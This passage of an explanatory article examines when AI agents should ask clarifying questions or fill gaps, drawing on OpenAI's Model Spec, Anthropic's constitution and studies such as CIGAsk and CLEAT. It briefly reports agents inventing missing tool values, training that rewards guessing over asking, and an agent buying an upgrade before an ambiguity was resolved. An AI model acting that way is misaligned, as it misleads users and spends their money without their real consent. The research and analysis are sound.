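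*LHAW* lists the delay while work is blocked as one of three drawbacks of asking, along with the interruption and the loss of trust if the agent asks too many questions. The delay matters more when the agent asks late. A question on Wednesday may do almost no harm, but the same question ten minutes before the last delivery slot closes could mean no soup on Saturday. The agent should ask early and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as writing out how to prepare the carrots.

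### When the answer is wrong

The basic rule leaves out the chance that the user's answer is wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that remember users' preferences, includes the answer's error rate in the cost of asking. If the answer is wrong with probability *ε*, asking costs *c* + *εL*. For the number of guests, a 5% error rate raises the cost of asking from 2 to 3.5, which equals the table's cost for stating an assumption. But a user who is mistaken about the number of guests would also be less likely to correct a wrong assumption, so the cost of stating one would rise too.

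An agent can reduce this risk by considering the user's answer alongside its other evidence. If the calendar lists four guests and the user types "40", the agent should confirm the number before ordering food.

Questions can also prompt people to add requirements they didn't have before. Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On website tasks with complete instructions, where no question was needed, the share completed fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated users answered with constraints that weren't in the instructions. The checker scored the work against the original instructions, so some of the drop may reflect agents following those added constraints.

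### Rare but severe losses

A high probability of being right is not always enough to justify filling a gap silently. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that no guest has a relevant allergy and assigns a loss of 1,000 to a serious reaction. The expected loss from filling silently is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, ten times the loss of 2 from asking. Filling silently is the better choice only if the agent is more than 99.8% sure.

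Stating an assumption is a poor substitute for asking here. With *d* = 0.6 and *r* = 5, "I assumed that nobody has an allergy" would still carry a loss of about 8.6. The true figure may be higher, because a user who doesn't know about a guest's allergy can't catch the error from the statement. For the same reason, the agent should ask "Have you checked with your guests about allergies?" rather than "Any allergies?", which a user can answer with a quick no.

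The choice of 1,000 is arbitrary, and many people would object to weighing somebody's health against a minute of the user's time. A developer can avoid that comparison by requiring the agent to settle certain gaps before it acts, however confident it is. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that gives special attention to actions that are hard to reverse. The list of required questions has to be short, because an agent could justify asking about almost anything by imagining a large enough loss, and a user who has just answered ten questions about unlikely harms may not read the question about nuts.

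## What developers' published rules tell models to do

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have each published a document that covers when an agent should guess and when it should ask. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude. Both companies use these texts in training, so the documents can affect how an agent handles a gap before any developer or user has given it an instruction. They describe intended behaviour, though, and OpenAI says in the Spec that its released models do not yet fully reflect it.

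### How the Model Spec treats a gap

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI published at least five updates between September 2025 and October 2026. The first update added rules for agents that act in the world, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the latest came out on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sets out detailed rules on gaps in instructions, with several worked examples.

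Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule. Users and developers can override a user-level rule by explicitly asking for something else, and context can override a guideline even without an explicit request.

The most general rule on gaps is a root rule that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, considering what the user probably wants as well as the literal words. If that is still unclear, the model should give a robust answer (presumably one that works under several readings) or a safe guess, and state assumptions or ask questions as appropriate. An agent should be especially cautious and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. The same rule limits how far a model may go in serving the user's deeper goals. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest ways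 to approach that person but must never message them on its own initiative.

Another root rule covers ordinary gaps. The model should assume that users have much the same goals and preferences as an average, reasonable person, and should avoid asking trivial questions.

In a separate section on assumptions and clarifying questions, OpenAI asks the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, the same comparison expressed numerically in the earlier formulas. The model should look in files or on the web first and ask only if it is still unsure. It should attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, and where possible it should continue with preliminary work while it asks. This section is only a guideline, so a user can shift the balance against questions without mentioning them, for example by writing "I'm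 in meetings all day, just sort it out."

OpenAI's examples show when a model should answer first and when it should ask. If someone asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. Asking which one before giving any answer counts as a violation. But if someone asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask about the tone and special memories, and a finished generic card counts as a violation. The model can guess which Rochester is likelier, but only the user has the memories. The second ruling is debatable, because a short draft alongside the questions would take seconds to read, and OpenAI otherwise wants models to make an attempt.

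In a third example, a developer wants some Python code translated into JavaScript and tells the model to output only valid code, so asking a question would break that rule. In the approved answer, the model assumes that the code will run in Node.js, a common environment for JavaScript outside a browser, and notes this in a code comment. An agent that can't ask a question can still state its assumption where the reader will find it.

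### Agreeing on limits before the work starts

Confirming every step of a long task would be impractical, so OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on a **scope of autonomy** that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. A product can set the scope through its design, or the agent can negotiate it with the user. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that the software can enforce it. Every scope also needs a time limit after which the agent stops.

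The agent and any other agent it hands work to must stay within the scope, even if the agent calculates that going outside it would benefit the user. A good scope settles the uncertainties with the most serious consequences, but it should not be so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, which OpenAI expects could get the user into the habit of approving everything.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to plan and book a business trip to London for 15–18 March, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. The user adds, "Go ahead and book everything through my saved travel account." In the approved reply, the agent lists its intended steps, assumes that the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, and asks for confirmation before booking anything.

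The user had given permission to book but set no spending limit. The reply lists its assumptions in a single question, so the user can approve them all with one "yes". But a busy user could do so without noticing a problem with the dates. "March 15-18" could mean leaving California on the 15th or arriving in London on the 15th. The reply assumes arrival, but doesn't mention that the user would then have to leave on the 14th, because flights from California normally land the next day.

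OpenAI also wants agents to minimize side effects and to prefer actions they can easily reverse. In its example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved reply, the agent offers to show the user a list of newsletters they haven't opened in months before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails so the user can recover them.

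Only the first half of that reply fills a gap. "Newsletters I don't read" is vague, and the list lets the user set the threshold. "Delete" is clear, but the agent proposes something else because a mistake would be hard to undo. This seems to conflict with the guideline on questions, which lets an agent take any action logically necessary for the request without waiting for approval, as long as it tells the user. Deleting emails is surely necessary for a request to delete them. The most likely explanation is that the rule on side effects was a root rule in that version and so outranked the guideline.

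In October 2026, OpenAI moved that rule down to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change at least makes it clearer that a user who replies "Delete them, I don't need a list" should get what they asked for.

### Using what the agent remembers

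According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company revised the spec in October 2026 because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version organises the rules around five values. One of them is care, which includes following the relevant social and professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). This gives a model a reason to fill many small gaps as a competent cook or accountant would.

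The revision also adds a section on memories, earlier conversations and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, lists several of the new rules. The model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and it should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed.

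Suppose the soup user once ordered gluten-free bread for a visitor. Under these rules, the agent could sensibly ask whether that visitor is coming on Saturday, but it should not conclude that the household always eats gluten-free bread.

The agent also has to consider who will read what it writes. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Likewise, if the agent knows from an old email that one guest has a bowel disease, it can leave an ingredient off the shopping list, but it shouldn't explain why in an invitation to the whole group.

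### What Claude's constitution adds

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. When instructions have gaps, Anthropic therefore leaves more to the model's understanding of the person it is helping.

Anthropic distinguishes between a person's immediate desires (the particular results they ask for), final goals (the purposes behind those results), and background standards (unstated standards that a good response should still meet). In the soup request, the immediate desires are a grocery order and a cooking plan, and the final goal is a good dinner on Saturday. The background standards might include carrots that are still fresh by then and a plan in the units the user cooks with.

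Background standards are one reason clarifying questions can't fill every gap. If an agent asks, "Is there anything else I should know?", hardly any user will reply that the carrots should be fresh, so the agent has to know that already.

Anthropic wants Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. An agent would read the soup request too literally if it ordered no stock because the card gives no amount for it. It would read the request too liberally if it added a starter and a dessert because the final goal is a successful dinner party. Simply telling a model to think harder about what the user wants could reduce the first error but increase the second.

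OpenAI also worries about liberal readings. In a passage from the October 2026 Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, it warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out something the user may have overlooked, such as that they would probably regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has already made.

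The constitution also covers long tasks that Claude carries out on its own, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should take particular care over potentially destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

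### The soup request under both documents

Neither company discusses lentil soup, but their rules support similar behaviour for most of the request.

| Gap | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | Assume an average cook's taste and don't ask | Treat sensible seasoning as a background standard and don't ask |
| Guests | Check the calendar, then ask or propose a number for the user to confirm | Ask if the number is still unclear, and write the rest of the plan in the meantime |
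| Purchase | Agree on a maximum cost, then order within it | Fill the basket, and pause before paying if the order would be hard to undo |

"Order what I need" requires the agent to buy food, so neither document gives it much reason to ask whether it may buy anything. It is still unclear how much the agent may spend and whether the user should see the basket first.

The documents differ mainly in when the agent should raise this. An agent given a scope of autonomy asks at the start, when the user is probably still there to answer but the agent doesn't yet know the prices. An agent following Anthropic's advice pauses just before acting, when it can show a full basket and its total but the user may have gone to bed. A developer can combine the two by having the agent agree on a £40 limit with the user at the start and pause at the checkout only if the basket costs more.

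It is also unclear whether Anthropic's caution about destructive actions covers ordering groceries. A mistaken order wastes money and is a nuisance to return, but it doesn't destroy anything. If the shop allowed free cancellation until Friday, Claude could reasonably place the order and tell the user how to change it.

### The dispute over silent filling

The formulas for deciding when to ask count a question as an inconvenience and a wrong guess as a loss. People can agree on the size of both and still disagree about whether an agent should fill a gap silently, because they have different views about which decisions belong to the user.

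Its defenders can point out that people delegate work partly to avoid thinking about it. A user who must approve the pan, the salt and the brand of stock still makes most of the decisions. Each question also uses up attention that the user may need for a more important one. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. The concern is **approval fatigue**, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them and approve by reflex.

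The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the actions may deserve approval. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times and the user rejects 7 actions, all of them harmful. The approval rate is 93% whether those were the only harmful actions or the user approved another 7. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know how many harmful actions users approved. Permission prompts are also easier to answer without thinking than a clarifying question such as "How many guests are coming?" But even if users read every prompt, 93 of the 100 interruptions don't change what the agent does.

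The main objection to silent filling is that users can't correct a choice they don't know about. The problem is worse for people who differ from the average user the agent assumes. If most households eat wheat bread, an agent that always buys it will usually be right, but it will fail the same households every week. Silent filling can also conflict with OpenAI's honesty rules, under which its models should be forthright about anything in their actions that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential.

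A defender of silent filling can accept this and still fill gaps silently when the choice would surprise nobody, such as which pan to use. When there are many side effects to report, OpenAI suggests summarising the main ones and giving a more detailed record on request. Users who want to know which brand of stock was chosen could then check the record, and others would not have to read about it.

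The case for stating assumptions is that the user can correct them. OpenAI added a version of this to ChatGPT in March 2026. According to its release notes, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start, and the user can redirect the model while it works.

But stating an assumption can shift responsibility to the user without giving them any control. If an agent pays for the food and only then writes "I assumed a budget of £60", the developer can point to that notice when the user complains, as companies do with small print. This objection is much weaker if the agent states the assumption before paying and gives the user time to read it, as in the London example.

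The argument for asking is that some choices belong to the user even when the agent would guess correctly. Suppose the user's table seats four, and the agent correctly works out from old messages which three friends the user would most like to invite, then sends the invitations. The cost formula would count this as a success, but the user might still object because choosing the guests was their decision.

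However, users also exercise their right to choose when they delegate. Someone who says "You pick the bread" has made a decision, and an agent that then asks "Rye or sourdough?" is ignoring it. If the agent asks so often that the user answers without reading, the user is no longer really exercising that right.

This is a strong objection to frequent questions, but it justifies not asking only when the user has delegated the choice. "Order what I need" clearly delegates the selection of carrots, but much less clearly the decision about how much of the household's money to spend. A scope of autonomy handles this fairly well, because the user can decide once, at the start, which choices to delegate. But users can delegate only their own choices. A user who says "just sort it out" may not care which bread the agent buys, but a guest with a nut allergy does, and the guest hasn't delegated that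 choice.

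## Getting an agent to notice a gap and ask about it

A rule for when a question is worth asking doesn't help an agent that never considers asking. To fill a gap by asking, an agent has to notice that something is missing, choose to ask instead of guessing, and ask a question whose answer provides the missing information. An agent with the soup card could fail at any of these steps. It might order for four people without noticing that nobody gave a number. It might write in its reasoning that the number is missing and order for four anyway. Or it might ask "Can you tell me more about the dinner?" and learn only that it starts at seven.

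*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of tool-using agents that must consult a user, found all three failures. It also found that some agents asked several questions at once and then applied a reply to the wrong question. An agent that asks several questions in one message should therefore record which question each reply answers.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested the first two abilities separately. They used 1,000 questions that people had labelled as ambiguous (575) or clear (425). For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test, ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, the models were told to answer the questions, and a separate model checked whether the replies contained a clarifying question. The table shows results for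 six of the ten models. The first three columns are from tests without supporting text, and the last is from tests that included Wikipedia passages on the subject.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
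| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o identified four in five of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only one in 200. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity without showing it.

The second column weakens that conclusion. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, so it would have asked about most of them if it had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. These models therefore needed to recognize ambiguity better as well as ask more readily. The prompt in the second test also discouraged questions, since it told the models to answer. And a reply that named all three Annies would have counted as a plain answer, although it would have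 served the user well.

The passages raised the models' average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made the models even less likely to ask the user a question. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a supporting passage as a sign that the question can be answered. GPT-4o's judgments partly fit this explanation. With passages, it called fewer questions of both kinds ambiguous, but the drop was larger for the clear ones, so it distinguished the two kinds slightly better. If a soup agent searches the web and finds a good lentil soup recipe that serves four, it could make the same mistake and treat the request as complete, although the recipe contains no information about Saturday's guests.

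The models also noticed some kinds of ambiguity more than others. Compared with people, they too often attributed ambiguity to two things sharing a name, and too rarely to a missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" The researchers whom Wen and colleagues followed also left scope out of their questions more often than anything else.

All ten models are now old. The newer GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but still on only a small minority of the questions stripped of information.

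### Inventing what a tool requires

A tool's required fields can help an agent notice a gap, but they also give it a reason to fill in every field. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Ask* that agents tend to make up missing values. For example, when a user asks "How is today's weather" and the weather service requires a location, the agent makes one up.

To see what real instructions lack, Wang and colleagues gave ten volunteers the descriptions of 100 online services and had each write one instruction per service. They then sorted the flawed instructions among the 1,000:

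- 56.0% lacked key information, such as the time in "Set an alarm to wake me up".
- 17.3% contained an error, such as a mistyped password.
- 15.3% wanted something the tool couldn't do.
- 11.3% had several possible referents, such as a film title shared by more than one version.

Noisy ToolBench is a test made by putting the same four flaws into 200 sound instructions. The proposed remedy, Ask-when-Needed, is a prompt that adds a step before every tool call. The model compares the user's request with the tool's requirements, asks about anything missing or doubtful, and waits for the answer before making the call. In the reported results, this clearly outperformed existing prompts across eight models.

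Ask-when-Needed suits tasks with required fields, such as filling in a payment form or setting an alarm. It helps less with gaps that no field reveals, such as an allergy. It could also lead to too many questions, since a required field may have an obvious default. Noisy ToolBench would reveal only part of that problem. It counts irrelevant and repeated questions, but every instruction in it has a flaw, so it doesn't measure how often an agent asks unnecessary questions when the instruction was fine.

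### What people do with unclear instructions

A human helper is one possible standard for an agent. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a building task in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't build, so they gave instructions to the other player, the builder, who placed the blocks.

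The builders almost never asked about ambiguous references. Experts had marked 40 references in the conversations as having more than one possible meaning. For 24 of them, the possible meanings were earlier parts of the conversation, and only one of these references was close to the subject of a later clarifying question. For the other 16, the possible meanings were objects in the game, and the builders asked about none of these references. In one case, the architect referred to "the previous one", and the builder picked a block and built on it. The architect objected ("not the one you just placed"), and the builder corrected the work and asked, "like that?"

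Many of the ambiguities were harmless. When an architect said "that's perfect", the builder didn't need to know exactly what "that" referred to. Builders did ask when the instruction left out a property of the task, such as "what color blocks?" or "how should they be oriented". They also tended to act first and check afterwards, which the models in the study never did.

The models asked more about references than the human players did. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous objects. But its instructions required it to include a question if anything was unclear, and the players had no such rule, so the difference doesn't show that models are naturally more careful than people.

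The builders' habit makes sense because the architect watched the blocks go up and could object within seconds, and removing a block took almost no effort. In terms of the earlier formulas, the chance of catching an error was close to 1 and the loss from repairing it was close to 0, so acting on a presumption and showing the result was better than asking. This still sometimes went wrong, as when one builder misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to carry out an extensive revision.

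Human practice is therefore a good guide for an agent when the conditions are similar. An agent can sensibly draft the cooking plan and ask "Like this?" to find out whether the user wants the soup smooth, but it should ask how many people are coming before it pays for the food. An agent also works much faster than a builder in Minecraft, so it could send six invitations before the user has read the first one.

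### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the training text, a field labeled "quantity" nearly always contains a quantity, and recipes don't stop to ask how many people will be eating. Wang and colleagues attribute the invented values to this training, because a plausible number is the most likely continuation whether or not anybody supplied one. Their explanation is reasonable, but the tendency to invent values doesn't by itself prove it.

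Later training can strengthen the habit of guessing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a grader sees only the first reply and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 40% chance of being right then scores 0.4 on average, while a question always scores 0, so even a very poor guess is better than asking. If the grader instead scored the answer given after the user replied, a question that led to a correct answer 90% of the time would average 0.9. Su and Cardie make a similar argument about human raters, who tend to prefer replies that look finished and helpful.

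Showing a model examples of good questions may not be enough to change this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, first trained a model to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarification. The model answered better afterwards but asked no questions in the main test. Several groups have therefore tried to reward questions directly, which requires a way to score them.

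### Scoring a question by what its answer reveals

One possible score is **information gain**, the amount by which an answer shifts the agent's belief towards the truth. If *P* is the probability the agent gives to the true answer, then:

*information gain = log P(truth, after the reply) − log P(truth, before the reply)*

Suppose ten guests are coming, but the soup agent thinks there is an 80% chance of four and a 20% chance of ten. Here is the gain from three questions, using natural logarithms.

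| Question and reply | Probability of ten afterwards | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| "How many guests?" "Ten." | 1.00 | log(1.00 ÷ 0.20) = 1.61 |
| "Is it a big dinner?" "Yes." | 0.43 | log(0.43 ÷ 0.20) = 0.76 |
| "Anything else I should know?" "No." | 0.20 | log(0.20 ÷ 0.20) = 0 |

The second row assumes that a user would say "yes" 90% of the time with ten guests and 30% of the time with four. The overall chance of a "yes" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of ten guests after a "yes" is 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 0.43. The third reply doesn't change the probability because the user would say it in either case.

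A reply can also mislead. If four people are coming but the user calls it a big dinner, the probability of four falls from 0.80 to 0.57 and the gain is −0.34.

Before it asks, the agent doesn't know which reply it will get, so it has to average the gain over the possible replies. "How many guests?" gains 1.61 if the answer is ten and log(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.22 if the answer is four. The expected gain is 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.50. During training, the true answer is recorded, so a program can score the actual reply instead.

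### A bonus for asking at the right time

Li and colleagues used this score in a training method called CIGAsk, named for counterfactual information gain. They worked mainly with questions about company accounts. In one example, a table listed figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" without giving a year.

Training goes through these steps:

1. The model makes five attempts at each question. In each attempt it can ask up to three clarifying questions before it answers.
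2. GPT-4o plays the user. It knows which year the user meant, and replies briefly to whatever the model asks.
3. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, calculates the probability of the correct final answer with the user's reply and again with the reply deleted. The difference between the logarithms is the information gain. The program limits it to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3.
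4. At the end of the attempt, the model receives a score for its answer and a bonus or penalty for its decision to ask.

The bonus depends on whether people had labelled the question as ambiguous:

| | Asked | Didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The score needs both the information gain and the bonus for asking. In the soup example, "How many guests?" would get 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48 for its information and 0.30 for asking, before any rescaling. "Anything else I should know?" would get nothing for its information but still get the 0.30. The bonus alone would therefore give the model less reason to ask the better question. If the score used only information gain, an attempt without questions would get no score, good or bad, for not asking.

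The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Version | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompt: always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt: ask if needed | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
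| CIGAsk without information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |

A model told to decide for itself whether to ask for clarification did so more often when a question was clear than when it was ambiguous. After training, it asked much more often about ambiguous questions. Its clarifying questions also improved. For the table with two years, a prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", received a rewording of the original question, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and answered correctly.

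Only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so asking about 26% of the clear ones produces many unnecessary requests. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, making three in five of its requests unnecessary. Gemma-2-9B did much better with the same training. It asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and 3.1% of the clear ones, which makes about one request in six unnecessary.

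Developers who want to copy the method need a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training example. A dinner plan, unlike an accounts table, may have several correct answers, and people would not always agree about which requests are ambiguous.

### A reward for moving towards the user's goal

Deng and colleagues applied a similar score to agents that use tools, in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They left the agent unchanged and trained a second, much smaller model, the clarifier, to monitor it. After each tool result, the clarifier either asks the user one question or stays silent.

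The true goal here is a whole description, such as the order number, the item and the payment method, so the program measures how probable that text is. It adds up the logarithms for the goal's tokens and divides by their number, so that long goals don't count for more:

*reward = average log probability of the goal's tokens after the exchange − the same average before it*

Silence leaves the probability unchanged and earns 0. A question therefore has to be better than nothing to be worth asking.

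In one case, a customer wanted to swap a pair of trainers for grey leather ones in size 10 and had a gift card to use. Before the agent asked anything, the average log-probability of the tokens in the goal was −3.26. Asking how the customer wanted to pay brought out the gift card's number and raised the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. The probability of each token nearly doubled, on average. Asking only whether the customer still wanted the grey trainers lowered the average slightly, for a reward of −0.05.

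Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the share of tasks completed from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and lengthened the exchange by only 0.3 steps. A larger clarifier without this training asked more than twice as many questions and did slightly worse than having no clarifier. A question can also look sensible and still not help. When Deng and colleagues rewarded questions that another model judged good, the resulting clarifier cut their main test agent's success on the airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%.

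The gain was only 3.7 points, perhaps because clarification could add little more. The main test agent completed 15.4% of its tasks without a clarifier, 17.8% with one, and 18.0% when it received the user's full goal at the start. Nearly all its failures had causes other than missing information, so asking the user questions would not have prevented them.

The clarifier also runs late, because it waits for a tool result. One customer wanted a better cabin for "up to $600", which could have meant the price of the upgrade or of the whole trip. The clarifier asked which one the customer meant only after the agent had bought the upgrade. That order is safe when a tool only looks something up, but the check has to come before a purchase or any other side effect.

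### Asking only if it improves the result

Like entropy, information gain doesn't measure how much an answer matters. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to predict a coin toss. The agent can be told either the result or an unrelated number between 1 and *K*. If *K* is more than 2, the number carries more information, but only the result helps the agent predict the toss.

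Huang and colleagues therefore score a question by what it adds to the result:

*residual query value = expected result if the agent asks first − expected result if it carries on*

"Carries on" means doing whatever the agent would have done by itself, including asking a question of its own. The value is zero if the agent would have succeeded anyway or if it ignores the answer. The earlier formulas for the value of information instead assume that the agent makes the best use of what it learns.

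To estimate a question's value, the program stops a task partway through and runs it several times from there with the same hidden user goal. Normally it runs the agent twice without an added question, twice with a question that looks promising, and once with a different question. Suppose the soup agent scores 0.4 and 0.6 without a question, 0.9 and 0.8 after asking about guests, and 0.5 after asking about the brand of stock. Using the average scores, the value of the question about guests is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35, and the value of the one about stock is 0.

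These results train a small program called the controller to predict the value of each possible question, and train the agent to choose questions and act on the answers. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and, if that value is above zero, asks it.

Training has to be repeated in rounds because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. A question about guests becomes less useful if the soup agent learns to look in the calendar, but more useful if it learns to adjust a recipe correctly for ten. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tried.

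Two of their examples show that an agent also has to learn how to handle some gaps without asking and how to use the answers it gets. In the first, the user wanted a program to calculate an average from a table but didn't specify the column. The untrained model wrote a program that always used the first column, while the trained one wrote a program that let the user name a column. This removes the gap without a question, much as a cooking plan could give amounts per person. In the second, a traveller asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the phrase into a flight search, which failed. The trained model correctly interpreted it as a request for a single airline.

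With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. When the researchers used information gain instead of their own measure to choose which questions to try in training, and kept everything else the same, success on airline tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, below the 26.7% achieved with no guidance. This may be because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

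### Why a high asking rate proves little

CLEAT asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test called IN3. That figure alone is weak evidence that CLEAT notices gaps, since an agent that asked about everything would score 100%. In the CIGAsk experiment, a model given the always-ask prompt asked every time, and its answers were worse than those of a model that never asked.

Accuracy across all instructions is a more useful figure because it includes the clear ones, on which the agent should go ahead without asking. CLEAT made the right choice on 83.95% of all instructions, compared with 65.74% for the same model before training and 77.47% for the best alternative. This figure measures only the decision to ask. The agent's questions recovered only 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance.

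A correct final answer doesn't prove that the agent's questions worked either. In another test, where each problem was missing information, CLEAT answered 48.4% correctly but recovered everything it needed in only 34.9%. In at least 13.5% of the problems, it reached the right answer without everything it needed, perhaps by guessing. A developer should look at four figures together: how often the agent asks when it should, how often it asks when it shouldn't, how much of the missing information the replies recover, and how often the task succeeds.

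### Users who always know the answer

In all three training methods, a language model simulates the user. Training requires many thousands of questions, most of them bad, and hiring people to answer them would be impractical. But the agent learns to adapt its questions to this particular simulated user, including its weaknesses.

Deng and colleagues' first simulated user was so cooperative that it answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon learned to ask little else, so they replaced the simulated user with a stricter one that answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked."

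A careless simulated user causes a different problem. When Li and colleagues used a smaller model in that role, its replies matched the hidden goal in only one of the eight cases they checked. For example, it named the wrong expense when asked which one it meant. The model trained with this user asked about only 46.2% of the ambiguous questions, presumably because asking had often failed to help.

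Better simulated users make few outright mistakes. *AppWorld-UL* checked 312 replies and judged only four to be wrong. The test was whether a person with the same information might reply that way, which is easier than predicting what people will do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users directly with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who did customer service tasks with the same agent, and concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tries to narrow the difference by modelling its users on real conversations between programmers and coding agents, because people vary in how much they disclose and how often they change their minds. However, its simulated users still answer from a detailed document that sets out everything they want.

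The person with the soup card has no such document. They may not have decided whether to invite the neighbours, and might answer "How many guests?" with "Not sure yet, six or seven?" Asking could also change how the user treats the agent's response. *Is That Clear?* (2026) investigates whether people who have answered a clarifying question feel better understood, and whether this affects how much they rely on the response they then get and how critically they read it. If it makes them less critical, a user asked about guests might check the shopping list less carefully and miss that the agent did not ask about allergies.

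## Measuring what questions recover in long tasks

An agent that repairs software or prepares a payroll may take dozens of actions before it finishes, so testers judge its questions mainly by whether they prevent a wrong final result. Testers start with a task the agent can already do, remove a piece of information, and run the task again with and without someone the agent can ask. Each version needs several runs because the agent can guess differently each time.

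For the soup agent, a tester could start from a request that includes "for six people" and compare four conditions:

| Request | Can the agent ask? | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | What the agent can do |
| "Six people" removed | No | The damage from the gap |
| "Six people" removed | Yes | What questions recover |
| Complete | Yes | Needless questions, and any harm they do |

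The first three scores give the share of the loss that the questions recover:

*share recovered = (score with questions − score without) ÷ (score on the complete request − score without)*

If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the complete request, 40% with the gap and 70% when it can ask about the gap, its questions recover 30 of the 50 lost percentage points, or 60%.

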